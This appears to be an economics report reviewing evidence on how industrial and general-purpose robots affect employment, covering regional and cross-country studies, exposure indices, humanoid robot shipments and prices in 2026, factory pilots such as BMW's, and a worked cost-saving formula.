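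To remove the effect of rising orders, the economists predicted which firms were likely to automate from conditions at the start of the period, not from the firms' robot purchases. They calculated each firm's exposure by multiplying other firms' robot use in the same industry by the share of the firm's own jobs that robots could do.

Annual employment growth at a firm with 52% of its jobs replaceable, relative to a firm in the same industry with 20%, was 0.36 percentage points lower in industries well suited to robots than in industries poorly suited to them. By a rough estimate, adopting robots for reasons other than growth lowered a firm's employment by 2.8% a year relative to firms without robots.

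Adding machines for lifting, loading and welding to the definition of robots halved the estimated job loss, which was then no longer distinguishable from zero. This supports one explanation of the dispute, that most equipment makes workers more productive while robots replace them. The result also fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which a faster press raises employment but a robot may not.

The French result is still fragile. The estimated loss was just as large among firms that never imported a robot. These firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, which import records miss, or lost business to competitors with robots. The exposure measure may also reflect some other change that harmed firms with many replaceable jobs. And the loss disappeared when the economists measured suitability with American robot data for 13 broad sectors, though they consider those data too coarse.

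The dispute also helps explain the pooled results. According to Guarascio and colleagues, studies that did not try to separate the effect of robots from that of growth reported better results for employment. A literature that includes both kinds of study will contain both positive and negative estimates.

### American results after 2005

American estimates also vary with the period. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same 722 commuting zones as Acemoglu and Restrepo, but from 2005 to 2016 and in five-year intervals. Exposure to robots reduced employment and wages in the earlier intervals and raised both in the later ones. ITIF, a think tank, reported the size of the later job gain in the title of its 2023 summary of the research, *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs*.

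The car industry drove the change. Chung and Lee argue that automation and digital technology made car plants more productive and created new tasks, and that suppliers and other local businesses benefited. In a 2020 draft, they also pointed to collaborative robots, which are arms that can work beside people, and to the growing number of robots in industries that already used many. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which robots that improve at tasks they already do raise employment. The loss that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated also shrank when they extended the period to 2014.

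The results show that the link between robots and job losses in the United States changed over time, but they are weaker evidence that robots caused the later gains. American car production collapsed in the recession of 2008 and 2009 and then recovered, so towns with car plants, which were also the most exposed to robots, would have gained jobs in the later years even without new robots. The estimated effect went from about six jobs lost per robot to more than a dozen gained. That is a very large change for a technology that changed gradually, which suggests that the estimates include some of the car industry's recovery.

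Other evidence does not show effects turning positive with time. *Automation and Taxation* found no strongly significant effects on workers in Europe's automated industries after 2008, so the earlier losses there faded without becoming gains. In Germany, most factory job losses came after 2007. Guarascio and colleagues found that estimated long-run effects on employment were, if anything, worse than short-run ones, though not in all their tests.

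Some of the new jobs in Chung and Lee's results may have moved from other zones, and the results do not show whether the welders and assemblers who lost work before 2007 got any of them. ITIF nevertheless takes the results as evidence that robots do not displace workers on net.

### Why the United States did worse than Germany and Japan

The difference between firms and industries explains why studies within one country disagree, but not why findings differ between countries. Economists have compared whole regions in the United States, Germany and Japan, so the difference between firms and industries does not apply there.

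Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Benmelech and Zator found modest losses in Germany, where Dauth and colleagues found none overall, so the choice of method can change the result even within one country. The Japanese studies mainly used robot prices, while the American and German studies used the number of robots. American wage studies also appear to be biased toward negative results.

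Differences in method do not explain all of the disagreement. Dauth and colleagues used the American method, and their range of likely effects excludes the main American estimate. Guarascio and colleagues compared studies while adjusting for features such as the use of an instrument, the time horizon and the kind of worker. American studies still had clearly worse employment results than European ones, with a coefficient about 0.09 lower. The adjustment cannot show what causes this remaining gap.

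The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is demand for the products of the industries that bought robots. The car industry accounts for much of the result in both Germany and the United States. In Germany, far more new service jobs followed robots in car plants than robots in other plants, probably because carmakers could sell more abroad. In the United States, both the early losses and the later gains depended heavily on the car industry. In Japan, output grew more than twice as much as prices fell, and employment rose too. The same kind of robot in the same kind of plant was associated with job losses where sales grew little and job gains where they grew a lot.

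French evidence is consistent with this. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that robots raised sales more in industries whose customers switch easily between products, because a firm there can expand without cutting its prices much. Job losses also appeared smaller in these industries, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

One objection is that robots need to lower costs before sales can grow, and they seem to have done little to raise productivity. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and found a small boost at best, with strong evidence that researchers had favored positive results. Schneider works for VDMA, the German machinery industry's association, which makes this disappointing result more credible.

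He also found signs of diminishing returns and cites a study in which the gains were markedly smaller from 2008 to 2017 than before. If the average productivity effect is this small, the German and Japanese gains must come from unusually favorable industries or from sales that were growing for other reasons.

The main weakness of this explanation is that strong demand for cars could have led German and Japanese firms to buy robots and hire people at the same time, as the French firms apparently did. The instruments in those studies would not fully rule this out if car sales were rising worldwide. Unions and labor law probably matter too, though the German evidence links them more closely to who kept their jobs than to the total number of jobs.

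The market for what general-purpose robots help to produce is therefore a more reliable guide to their local labor market effects than the country where they are used. A forecast for warehouses would need an estimate of how much more people would order if delivery became cheaper, and that estimate cannot come from the car industry's experience.

### Data that would settle the question

Better data would have to cover robot buyers, their competitors and the workers at both, in several countries and with the same definition of a robot. The Dutch records come closest but cover one small country. They also rely on import data, which would miss many robots elsewhere. Japan and Germany account for half of the world's robot exports, according to Bonfiglioli and colleagues, so many of the robots in their factories are never imported.

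American data on robots have improved. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) links individual plants' robot imports from 1992 to 2021 to confidential census records. It compares similar firms on either side of state borders and finds that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to its average level. The data cover the years in which Chung and Lee found that losses turned into gains, so economists could use them to check whether the plants that hired people after 2009 were the ones that had bought robots.

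Researchers would also need to find robots that firms bought for some reason other than rising sales. A higher minimum wage is one such reason, but it can also affect hiring directly, which would obscure the effect of the robots. A subsidy available to only some of a group of similar plants would be a better test. If robots bought with such subsidies raised employment in German regions and lowered it in American ones, national conditions would be the cause of the difference. If the results were similar in both countries, the earlier gap probably came from differences in sales growth that had little to do with robots.

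## How concentrated in particular regions the effects would be

The effects of industrial robots were concentrated in particular places because a few industries bought most of the robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the United States, the car industry had 38% of all robots, and car plants cluster in a small number of towns. General-purpose robots could work in warehouses, building sites, hospitals and small factories, which exist in almost every region. Published measures of the jobs that robots could do suggest that exposure would be spread more evenly, though it would be highest in places that move goods, extract raw materials or build things. The more even the exposure, the less researchers can learn by comparing regions, and they could entirely miss a large fall in national employment.

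### The weight of the car industry

After cars, the biggest users of industrial robots were electronics (15% of robots), plastics and chemicals (10%) and metal products (7%). Together with cars, these industries had 70% of the total. Between 1993 and 2007, exposure rose by 0.27 to 0.67 robots per thousand workers in many parts of the United States, but by five to ten in parts of the Rust Belt and Texas.

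Most commuting zones differed little in their exposure to robots. Omaha, at the 25th percentile of exposure, and Pittsburgh, at the 75th, differed by about one robot per thousand workers. West Palm Beach, at the 1st percentile, and Detroit, at the 99th, differed by about nine. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people employed by 0.45 percentage points. By that estimate, robots would account for a gap of less than half a point between Omaha and Pittsburgh, and about four points between West Palm Beach and Detroit.

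The car industry's share of a zone's jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots. Comparing zones by exposure therefore largely means comparing car towns with everywhere else, and a researcher could mistake the effect of any other problem in car towns for an effect of robots.

Economists gauge this risk with Rotemberg weights. A shift-share estimate is a weighted average of separate estimates, one for each industry, and Rotemberg weights are the weights in that average. The car industry's weight in the main American estimates ranges from 50% to 90%, depending on the controls. Suppose its weight is 70% and competition from foreign carmakers reduced employment in car towns by 0.2 points for every robot per thousand workers. About 0.14 points of the estimated 0.45-point loss would then come from foreign competition rather than from robots.

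Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that other shocks in car towns may affect their estimates. To test this, they split each zone's exposure into robots in car plants and robots in all other industries, and estimated both effects at once. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people employed by 0.46 percentage points if it was in a car plant and by 0.37 points if it was in another industry. Wages fell by 0.91% and 0.72%, respectively. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

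The non-car estimate for employment is less precise, with a standard error of 0.12 compared with 0.07 for cars, but it is still clearly different from zero. The non-car estimate for wages is weaker. It was a loss of 1.14% with a standard error of 0.74 when the economists treated 1990–2000 and 2000–2007 as separate periods, which is consistent with no loss. When they left out the ten most exposed zones, seven of them in Michigan, the estimated employment loss rose from 0.45 to 0.57 points, so the result does not depend on Detroit and its neighbors.

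The non-car estimate is more relevant to general-purpose robots, since most of them would work outside car plants. It suggests that the American losses up to 2007 were not confined to one industry. The car industry's influence on the estimates is a bigger problem for the later job gains that Chung and Lee found, because car production slumped and then recovered.

### Jobs that general-purpose robots could do

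IFR's records of past purchases cannot show where a new kind of machine will go. Researchers have instead scored occupations by how much of the work suits robots. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, began with 78 documents on robotics, from which they drew up a list of 16 capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over rough ground and planning a route. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The score for an occupation o is:

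score(o) = Σₐ R(a) × w(o,a) / Σₐ w(o,a)

R(a) is the sum of the ratings for ability a across the 16 capabilities. It ranges from 0.31 for written expression to 11.75 for spatial orientation, which means knowing where you are in relation to other objects. The weight w(o,a) combines how important the ability is in the job and how much of it the job requires. Forklift drivers rank sixth out of 774 occupations because they rely on spatial orientation and precise control of a machine. Telemarketers rank near the bottom. The researchers rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

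| Job family | Workers in scored occupations (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 6.3 | 1.12 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.4 | 1.07 |
| Transportation and material moving | 9.2 | 1.01 |
| Factory production | 7.6 | 0.98 |
| Installation and repair | 6.1 | 0.92 |
| Building and grounds maintenance, including cleaning | 4.5 | 0.69 |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 | 0.22 |
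| Healthcare support | 2.1 | 0.00 |
| Sales | 12.1 | −1.00 |

Factory production, where robots have traditionally been used, is only one of six job families with high scores. The other five employ more than 26 million people in the scored occupations, over three times as many as production does. In retail, sales staff score low, but the people who stock shelves are in a high-scoring family because US statistics group them with warehouse workers.

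Some factories that bought few industrial robots are also highly exposed. Yarn mills, sawmills and makers of clothing accessories are among the ten most exposed of 250 industries, although textiles added hardly any robots between 1993 and 2007. Sartor and colleagues note that the cost of installing a robot and integrating it into production is a major barrier compared with the price of the machine, and that AI-controlled robots could reduce this cost. That would help small plants most, because they make short runs of many products.

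The scores rank occupations by exposure, and the researchers describe them as an upper bound on where automation could affect work. The scores leave out cost, safety rules and what robots can do today. They also cover all robots, including self-flying and self-driving ones, which is why airline pilots are among the 20 most exposed occupations. The ranking depends little on which language model does the rating, since a second model's occupation scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals.

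Anthropic's index measures the tasks that existing robots can perform, which account for 34% of all working hours in the United States. According to 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report, Anthropic distinguished between tasks that robots can do only in spaces designed for them, such as assembly lines, in fairly orderly places such as warehouses, and in unpredictable places such as public roads. The distinction matters for geography because robots that need purpose-built spaces will go to large plants, while those that can work in ordinary buildings could go anywhere.

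Driving and warehouse work rank near the top of both Sartor and colleagues' index and Anthropic's. Sartor and colleagues also give installation and repair a high score, whereas Anthropic finds that today's robots can do little general repair work even in highly controlled settings. Nursing also scores low on Anthropic's index. Schaal's index, which ranks tasks by how hard they are for AI in principle, puts construction and maintenance among the least exposed jobs.

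The indices disagree partly because they address different questions. Construction involves a lot of work that robots are eventually meant to do, but that work is especially hard for them. Schaal notes that such indices often agree poorly. An earlier index based on patents had a correlation of only 0.31 with one based on AI benchmarks. The safest reading is that warehouses and transport will change first, and that building sites and repair shops could follow much later or not at all. According to 최, Anthropic also expects physical automation to appear first in transport and logistics. Packing is an early candidate because robots can already do 97% of its tasks and can compete with people on cost.

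### From occupations to regions

Sartor and colleagues used each industry's mix of occupations to convert the occupation scores into industry scores, and combined these with 2019 employment data for 3,217 counties. They found that 18% of workers were in highly exposed industries, 37% in moderately exposed ones and 46% in industries with low exposure. Logging, trucking and coal mining had the highest scores, and warehousing ranked twentieth.

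| Place | Share of workers in highly exposed industries |
|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 7% |
| New York | 12% |
| Indiana | 23% |
| Kentucky | 24% |
| North Dakota | 28% |
| Wyoming | 31% |

Some of these places were already exposed to industrial robots. Parts of Kentucky added two to five robots per thousand workers from 1993 to 2007. Wyoming and North Dakota, by contrast, are at the top because mining and trucking employ a large share of their small workforces.

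A hypothetical example shows how little exposure varies between states. Suppose highly exposed industries add ten general-purpose robots per thousand workers and all other industries add two. Wyoming, with 31% of its workers in highly exposed industries, would then have an exposure of 0.31 × 10 + 0.69 × 2, or about 4.5 robots per thousand workers, compared with about 3.0 in New York. Wyoming would be one and a half times as exposed as New York, whereas the hardest-hit parts of the Rust Belt were more than seven times as exposed to industrial robots as much of the country.

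The comparison is not quite fair, because states are larger than commuting zones and averages over large areas hide extremes. Warehouses cluster around ports, airports and highway junctions, and a California average would hide a cluster like the one in the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles. County figures have the opposite problem, because the most extreme scores come from small rural counties where one industry dominates the data.

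Industry averages also obscure exposed jobs that exist everywhere. Hospitals and schools count as low-exposure industries because most of their staff are nurses, doctors and teachers, but they also employ cleaners, porters and kitchen workers, whose jobs are more exposed. If robots took over hospital cleaning, every town with a hospital would be affected, including many in states with low estimated exposure.

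### Why a regional comparison could find nothing

Suppose two regions are the same size, but 20% of jobs in region A are in the car industry, compared with 1% in region B. If car plants add 20 industrial robots per thousand workers and every other industry adds 0.5, region A's exposure is 0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 0.5, or 4.4 new robots per thousand workers. Region B's is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.695. If every industry instead adds five general-purpose robots per thousand workers, both regions have an exposure of 5, whatever their mix of industries.

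Assume that each robot per thousand workers really does lower the share of people employed by 0.4 points.

| | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Employment loss in A | Employment loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 4.4 | 0.695 | 1.76 points | 0.28 points | 1.02 points |
| General-purpose robots | 5 | 5 | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

With industrial robots, employment falls by 1.48 points more in region A than in region B. Dividing this by the difference in exposure, 3.705, gives the true effect, 0.4. With general-purpose robots, both regions lose the same amount, and the average loss is almost twice as large. A researcher comparing the two regions would see no difference and might attribute the fall in both to a recession or an aging population.

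If the regions have identical exposure, comparing them gives no estimate, because it would mean dividing by zero. Real regions would differ slightly, which could be worse, because the result would then depend on luck. Suppose exposure is 5.1 in region A and 4.9 in region B, and a new hospital happens to raise employment in region B by one point. Dividing one point by the difference of 0.2 gives an apparent loss of five points per robot, to which the true effect adds only 0.4. The same hospital would have shifted the estimate for industrial robots by just 0.27 points per robot.

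In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of trade between regions, a zone's employment also depends on national income, prices and profits, whose effects a comparison between zones cannot detect. For industrial robots, these national effects were mostly gains, so the regional estimates overstated the national loss. If general-purpose robots displaced workers in every region, the comparison would also miss most of that displacement, and the regional estimates could understate the national loss.

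AI software could make the regional effects of robots harder to measure. Sartor and colleagues compared their robot exposure scores with an index of exposure to AI language models and found that the 22 job families rank in almost opposite order on the two measures. In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low exposure to robots, but 58% are in industries with high exposure to AI. The regions least exposed to robots, which would serve as the comparison group, are therefore those where AI software could change the most jobs. If robots cut warehouse jobs in Kentucky while AI cut office jobs in New York, employment might fall equally in both, and a study comparing them would find no effect from robots. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of all working time goes to tasks exposed to robots or to language models, so few places are unexposed to both.

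Researchers could still use differences in timing. A retailer with 500 stores will not put robots in all of them in the same month, so researchers can compare employment around the early stores with employment around the later ones. This works only until the later stores get robots too, and the retailer may start in places where it has the most trouble hiring, which would distort the result. The comparison also requires records of where and when each robot began work, which IFR's national statistics do not provide.

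### Effects across borders

Robots can also affect regions that have none. Mexican factories assemble parts for American firms and ship the finished goods back, so a robot in Ohio may compete with a worker in Tijuana. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) measured this competition in Mexican local labor markets between 1990 and 2015. For each industry, he estimated how many new US robots did work that the industry might otherwise have sent to Mexico. He then divided those robots among Mexican regions according to each region's share of the industry's export jobs in 1990.

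Suppose American electronics firms add 2,000 robots, and 10% of them, or 200, compete with Mexican workers. A border city with 30% of Mexico's electronics export jobs is assigned 60 of those 200 robots. If 20,000 people work in the city, its exposure to foreign robots is three per thousand workers, even if no factory there owns a robot.

American firms might install robots because their Mexican suppliers are struggling, so Faber predicted US adoption from robot purchases in other countries, and each industry's reliance on Mexico from a general measure of offshoring. He found that in a region with average exposure, the share of people employed grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without US robots, which amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs in Mexico. The losses were greatest among machine operators with little education. Exports and the number of export factories fell by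 similar proportions, which supports the explanation that work returned to the United States or never left it.

*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) found less harm in Mexican data for 2004 to 2014. One more US robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7% but had no effect on overall wage employment. Both studies found that US robots reduced Mexican exports, but only Faber found that jobs were lost. Faber covers 15 more years and uses the pattern of export jobs in 1990, before most robots arrived, while Artuc and colleagues measured it in the 2000s. By then, some of the most vulnerable export work may already have gone, and workers who lost export jobs may have found others nearby.

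Colombia is an extreme case of exposure to robots abroad. Its firms had only 124 industrial robots in 2016, after a fivefold increase in five years, but more than 30% of its exports went to the United States. Counting only robots in Colombia would suggest that hardly any worker there was exposed. Faber also cites Stemmler's finding that foreign robots reduced factory employment in Brazil by reducing its exports of finished goods.

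Many of the jobs that general-purpose robots might do, such as cleaning and construction, cannot move between countries, so the robots would displace local workers. Clothes, however, can be sewn abroad. Sewing machine operators rank second on Sartor and colleagues' index, but most of the world's clothes come from countries such as Bangladesh and Vietnam, and few Americans still sew for a living. If robots learned to sew cheaply, most of the losses would fall on towns in Asia, which maps of American exposure leave out.

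It is less clear whether the robots would bring factory work back to rich countries. According to Faber, installation and integration add 40% to 150% to the price of an industrial robot, and the specialists who do this work are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico. General-purpose robots that need little integration would weaken this advantage, because a factory in Tijuana could set them up just as easily. But lower wages make robots less worth buying in Mexico. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a dataset covering about 2.3 million task-country combinations, counts a task as exposed only if technology can do it cost-effectively. The same packing task could therefore be exposed in Ohio but not in Mexico.

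### Early signs of concentration or spread

The most useful early figure would be the share of new general-purpose robots that goes to the largest customer industry. If warehouses or car plants took 38% or more, as the car industry did with industrial robots, the effects would again be concentrated in a limited number of places. A low share would not rule out regional concentration, because robots could go to many industries but still cluster in the regions where those industries are largest.

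How concentrated the effects are also depends on who buys the robots within an industry and where they put them. A warehouse company that used them only in its biggest distribution centers would concentrate the effects around a few highway junctions. A supermarket chain that used the same robots in all its stores would spread the effects almost as evenly as the population. Orders from cleaning contractors and hospitals would be the clearest sign that the effects will be widespread, since nearly every region has both. Early orders from car plants would be weak evidence either way, because these plants already have the engineers and spare money to test new machines.

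About two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes to system integrators, the firms that set it up, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found more integrators in the zones most exposed to robots. If general-purpose robots also need an integrator nearby, adoption should stay close to existing industrial centers. If companies can set them up without one, as their makers hope, small plants in remote towns could use them too.

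Job losses may show up in the data before counts of robots are available. Packing is a good occupation to watch because robots can already do nearly all of its tasks. If employment of packers fell only around large distribution centers, economists could still reasonably measure the effect by comparing regions. If it fell everywhere at about the same time, they would need to compare packers with workers in similar jobs that robots cannot yet do.

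## How fast and at what cost general-purpose robots are being adopted

Setting up an industrial robot usually costs more than buying it, which helps explain why these machines took decades to spread. Makers of general-purpose robots hope to avoid most of that cost by letting workers show the robots what to do. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. But most went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and entertainment venues, and BMW reports that the humanoids in its American plant are still slower than people. At current prices, whether a humanoid saves an employer a lot of money or none depends on modest differences in speed, reliability and setup cost.

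### Why industrial robots spread slowly

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that two-thirds of an industrial robot's cost goes to installing, programming and maintaining it. At that share, a $50,000 arm requires about $100,000 of other spending, mostly on system integrators. Faber's figures imply a smaller share, 29% to 60%.

This cost weighs most on factories that often change what they make. Suppose the $100,000 all goes to engineering for one job. A plant that makes the same part for five years, on one shift of 2,000 hours a year, spreads the money over 10,000 hours, or $10 an hour. A plant that changes its product every year has only 2,000 hours to recover it, or $50 an hour, which is more than a worker who costs $30 an hour, even before the plant pays for the arm. Most small manufacturers, unlike car plants, could not afford robots on these terms. The local shortage of integrators gave firms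 another reason to wait.

### Whether teaching by demonstration removes the cost

NVIDIA's robots learned new tasks from a few minutes of demonstrations. If that worked equally well in a factory, a plant that changes its product every year would need an afternoon to adapt its robots, instead of spending $100,000.

But programming is only part of an integrator's bill. Somebody still has to check that the robot is safe, fit it with a suitable gripper, repair it and connect it to the plant's other systems. For example, a robot that sorts parts in the order the assembly line needs them has to get the sequence of cars from the factory's production software. eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW's humanoid tests in South Carolina and Leipzig depend on this kind of groundwork in data, interfaces and IT.

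Setting up a humanoid robot still appears to be expensive. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employers pay Agility Robotics about $500,000 to test its humanoid, Digit, in their own buildings, enough to buy 17 humanoids at the average 2026 price. The fee may cover robots and support as well as setup, and early customers often pay for work that later ones won't need, so it is a poor guide to long-run cost. Still, it shows that an employer cannot yet set up Digit and teach it a job in an afternoon.

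Teaching robots by demonstration will probably change what setup costs depend on more than it eliminates them. An industrial robot needs new engineering for each job. A general-purpose robot may need one large effort to connect it to a company's software and safety procedures, after which each extra job is cheap. A supermarket chain could spread the cost of that work over 500 stores, but a workshop with 30 employees could not. Small plants may therefore not benefit most from easier integration, unless robot makers sell ready-made connections.

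Cheaper setup would also remove local jobs. Suppose a warehouse buys 100 humanoids at $29,600 each. If setup and maintenance again took two-thirds of the total cost, they would add $5.9 million. At $100,000 a year per technician, that would pay for about 20 jobs over three years. Working one shift at half human speed, the robots would do the work of 50 people, so the technicians' jobs would offset two-fifths of the jobs lost. Without the setup and maintenance work, the warehouse's town would lose those 20 jobs as well.

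Some of the work would reappear elsewhere. Robot foundation models need people to record demonstrations, and government data-collection centers were among the main buyers of humanoids in the first half of 2026. But those centers may not be near the warehouse.

### Shipments by maker and country

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, at least 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, bringing the year's total past 38,000. The third-quarter shares below come from ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a Russian news report that also draws on Counterpoint.

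| Maker | Shipped, January–June | Share, July–September | Approximate number, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | 28.8% | 4,600 |
| Unitree | more than 7,000 | 26.1% | 4,200 |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | 19.8% | 3,200 |
| Booster Robotics | under 650 | 5.3% | 800 |
| Galbot | more than 1,100 | 5.0% | 800 |
| All makers | more than 22,000 | 100% | more than 16,000 |

All five companies are Chinese. American makers are far behind, with Tesla and Figure AI each shipping a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025 (Fortune 2026). The biggest change during the year was at UBTech, which shipped about three times as many robots in the third quarter as in the previous six months. Its main customers are carmakers and electronics factories, but it has also introduced a model for reception and guidance work, and the totals combine factory and service robots.

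China is also the main buyer. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global that Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of demand in the first half of 2026. The firm counted 19,100 shipments, so fewer than 2,900 went to the rest of the world. U.S. factories alone install more than six times that many industrial robots in half a year, so humanoids cannot yet have had a measurable effect on any American commuting zone.

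These counts are rough. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to 25,000, the latter from IDC, another research firm, and estimates for 2025 range from 13,000 to 18,500. IFR's figure of about 7,000 for 2025 covers only full-size machines, while the other counts include many small robots built for research and performances. Analysts also rely heavily on the companies' own figures.

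### Who buys humanoids

More than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. About 19% went to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or fetching medicines in an unstaffed pharmacy, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. That means factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while companies worldwide installed around 300,000 industrial robots.

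Sellers reports a similar split from IDC, in which about 70% of shipments went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data centers and about 30% went to real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. Applied to IDC's totals, these shares imply shipments of roughly 3,000 humanoids for real-world work in all of 2025 and 7,500 in the first half of 2026. This fast growth counts against the view that companies will keep humanoids in demonstrations for many years.

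Much of the newest work is in public places, though, where a robot can be slow and still attract customers. DIGITIMES attributes most of the third quarter's growth to shops, theme parks and public venues. *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year and that Galbot has robots in about 200 shops. Some robots may displace nobody, such as one that performs a tea ceremony for tourists, but one that fetches medicines all night does a job that somebody might otherwise have had.

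Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. Humanoids are moving into industrial work more slowly than that, since these industries took about 18% in the first half of 2026 and their share would have to quadruple within about a year to meet the forecast. Counterpoint also forecast that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, which now looks too low because the total for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 is already 54,000.

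### Prices

The average humanoid shipped in the first half of 2026 cost about $29,600, according to Forbes, which divided IDC's estimate of revenue by its estimate of shipments. AgiBot took in close to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the same period, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Dividing that by AgiBot's 9,700 shipments gives a similar average of about $31,000 per robot, if nearly all the revenue came from humanoids.

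Prices vary widely around the average. Modern Robotics & A.I. lists Unitree's cheapest humanoid at $4,900, its most popular one at $13,500 and its H2 at $29,900, before tax and shipping. UBTech, which makes robots for factories, earned 590.3 million yuan from 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year, or roughly $96,000 each. That figure includes services, which an employer also has to pay for, so the robot alone costs less. The low prices in headlines are mostly for machines that laboratories and hobbyists buy.

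### Pilots in factories and warehouses

BMW has the longest public record of using general-purpose robots in the car industry. Figure AI's robots worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped build more than 30,000 cars, Sellers reports. They loaded about three parts per car and 390 per working day. A person loading one part every 30 seconds would load 390 parts in a little over three hours. The job was small, and because the assembly line set the pace, these figures are a poor measure of the robots' top speed.

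In June 2026 BMW brought in a newer model, Figure 03, to sort parts for the line (Boeriu 2026, *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*). Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at BMW, told the New York Times in August that the robots were "still slower than humans" but that development was moving quickly (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*). BMW has also begun testing another company's humanoid, AEON, in Leipzig.

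Other carmakers are at an earlier stage or have chosen different machines:

- Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, intends to have its robots arrange parts for human assemblers.
- General Motors is trying arms with hands but no legs, and Renault has introduced a robot without a head.
- Tesla started building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California in the last quarter of 2026.

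Elon Musk expects Tesla to need at least a year to reach production of 20,000 humanoid robots a week. At that rate, Tesla would build as many in two weeks as the whole industry shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Its record so far gives little support for such a large increase. Musk expects Tesla to start selling the robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

The most complete warehouse figures are for Agility's robot Digit. It has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic crates) for the logistics company GXO in Georgia, a volume Sellers considers small for a large distribution center. Agility reports that Digit also moved about 25,000 totes at plants of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy, which implies about 500 errors.

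Employers deciding whether to buy a robot need to know how fast it works compared with a person and how many hours it runs before someone has to help it. Totals of parts and totes handled do not measure either. Companies have an interest in publishing good numbers, so the lack of public figures on these two measures is mild evidence that robots still do worse than people.

Some engineers doubt that better humanoids would change this. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts that through 2028 fewer than 20 companies will put humanoids into regular production in manufacturing or supply chains. It expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to do better in busy warehouses for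 now. Those robots could also replace warehouse workers, so low humanoid adoption would not mean that the workers' jobs are safe.

### Working out the saving

For a robot that works more slowly than a person, the formula for the cost saving simplifies to:

S = 1 − R / (v × W)

R is the robot's cost per hour, W is the worker's, and v is the robot's speed as a fraction of the worker's. A robot that costs $10 an hour and works at half human speed needs two hours, and $20, to do what a person does in one hour. If the worker costs $30 an hour, the robot saves one third. At one-third speed, the same work costs $30 and the robot saves nothing.

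We can replace the $10 with actual prices. The table assumes that a robot lasts three years, works at half human speed and runs 2,000 hours a year on one shift or 4,000 on two. It leaves out power, repairs and supervision, except where UBTech's figure already includes some services. The last column uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's model to give the productivity effect as a percentage of the displacement effect. Employment falls if this percentage is below 100%.

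| Robot | Cost per hour | Cost of one worker-hour of output | Saving against a $30 worker | Productivity effect as share of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average humanoid, no setup cost | $4.93 | $9.87 | 67% | 107% |
| Average humanoid, setup and maintenance two-thirds of total | $14.80 | $29.60 | 1% | 2% |
| UBTech humanoid with services, one shift | $16.00 | $32.00 | −7% | no purchase |
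| UBTech humanoid with services, two shifts | $8.00 | $16.00 | 47% | 75% |

The same robot can raise employment slightly or reduce it almost as much as possible, depending on whether it needs integrators. The first row is too favorable because the average price reflects many small robots that could not do a packer's job. The table also uses a threshold of about 63% throughout, but the threshold would fall toward 33% if integrators became unnecessary. Running the UBTech robot for two shifts would then raise employment too.

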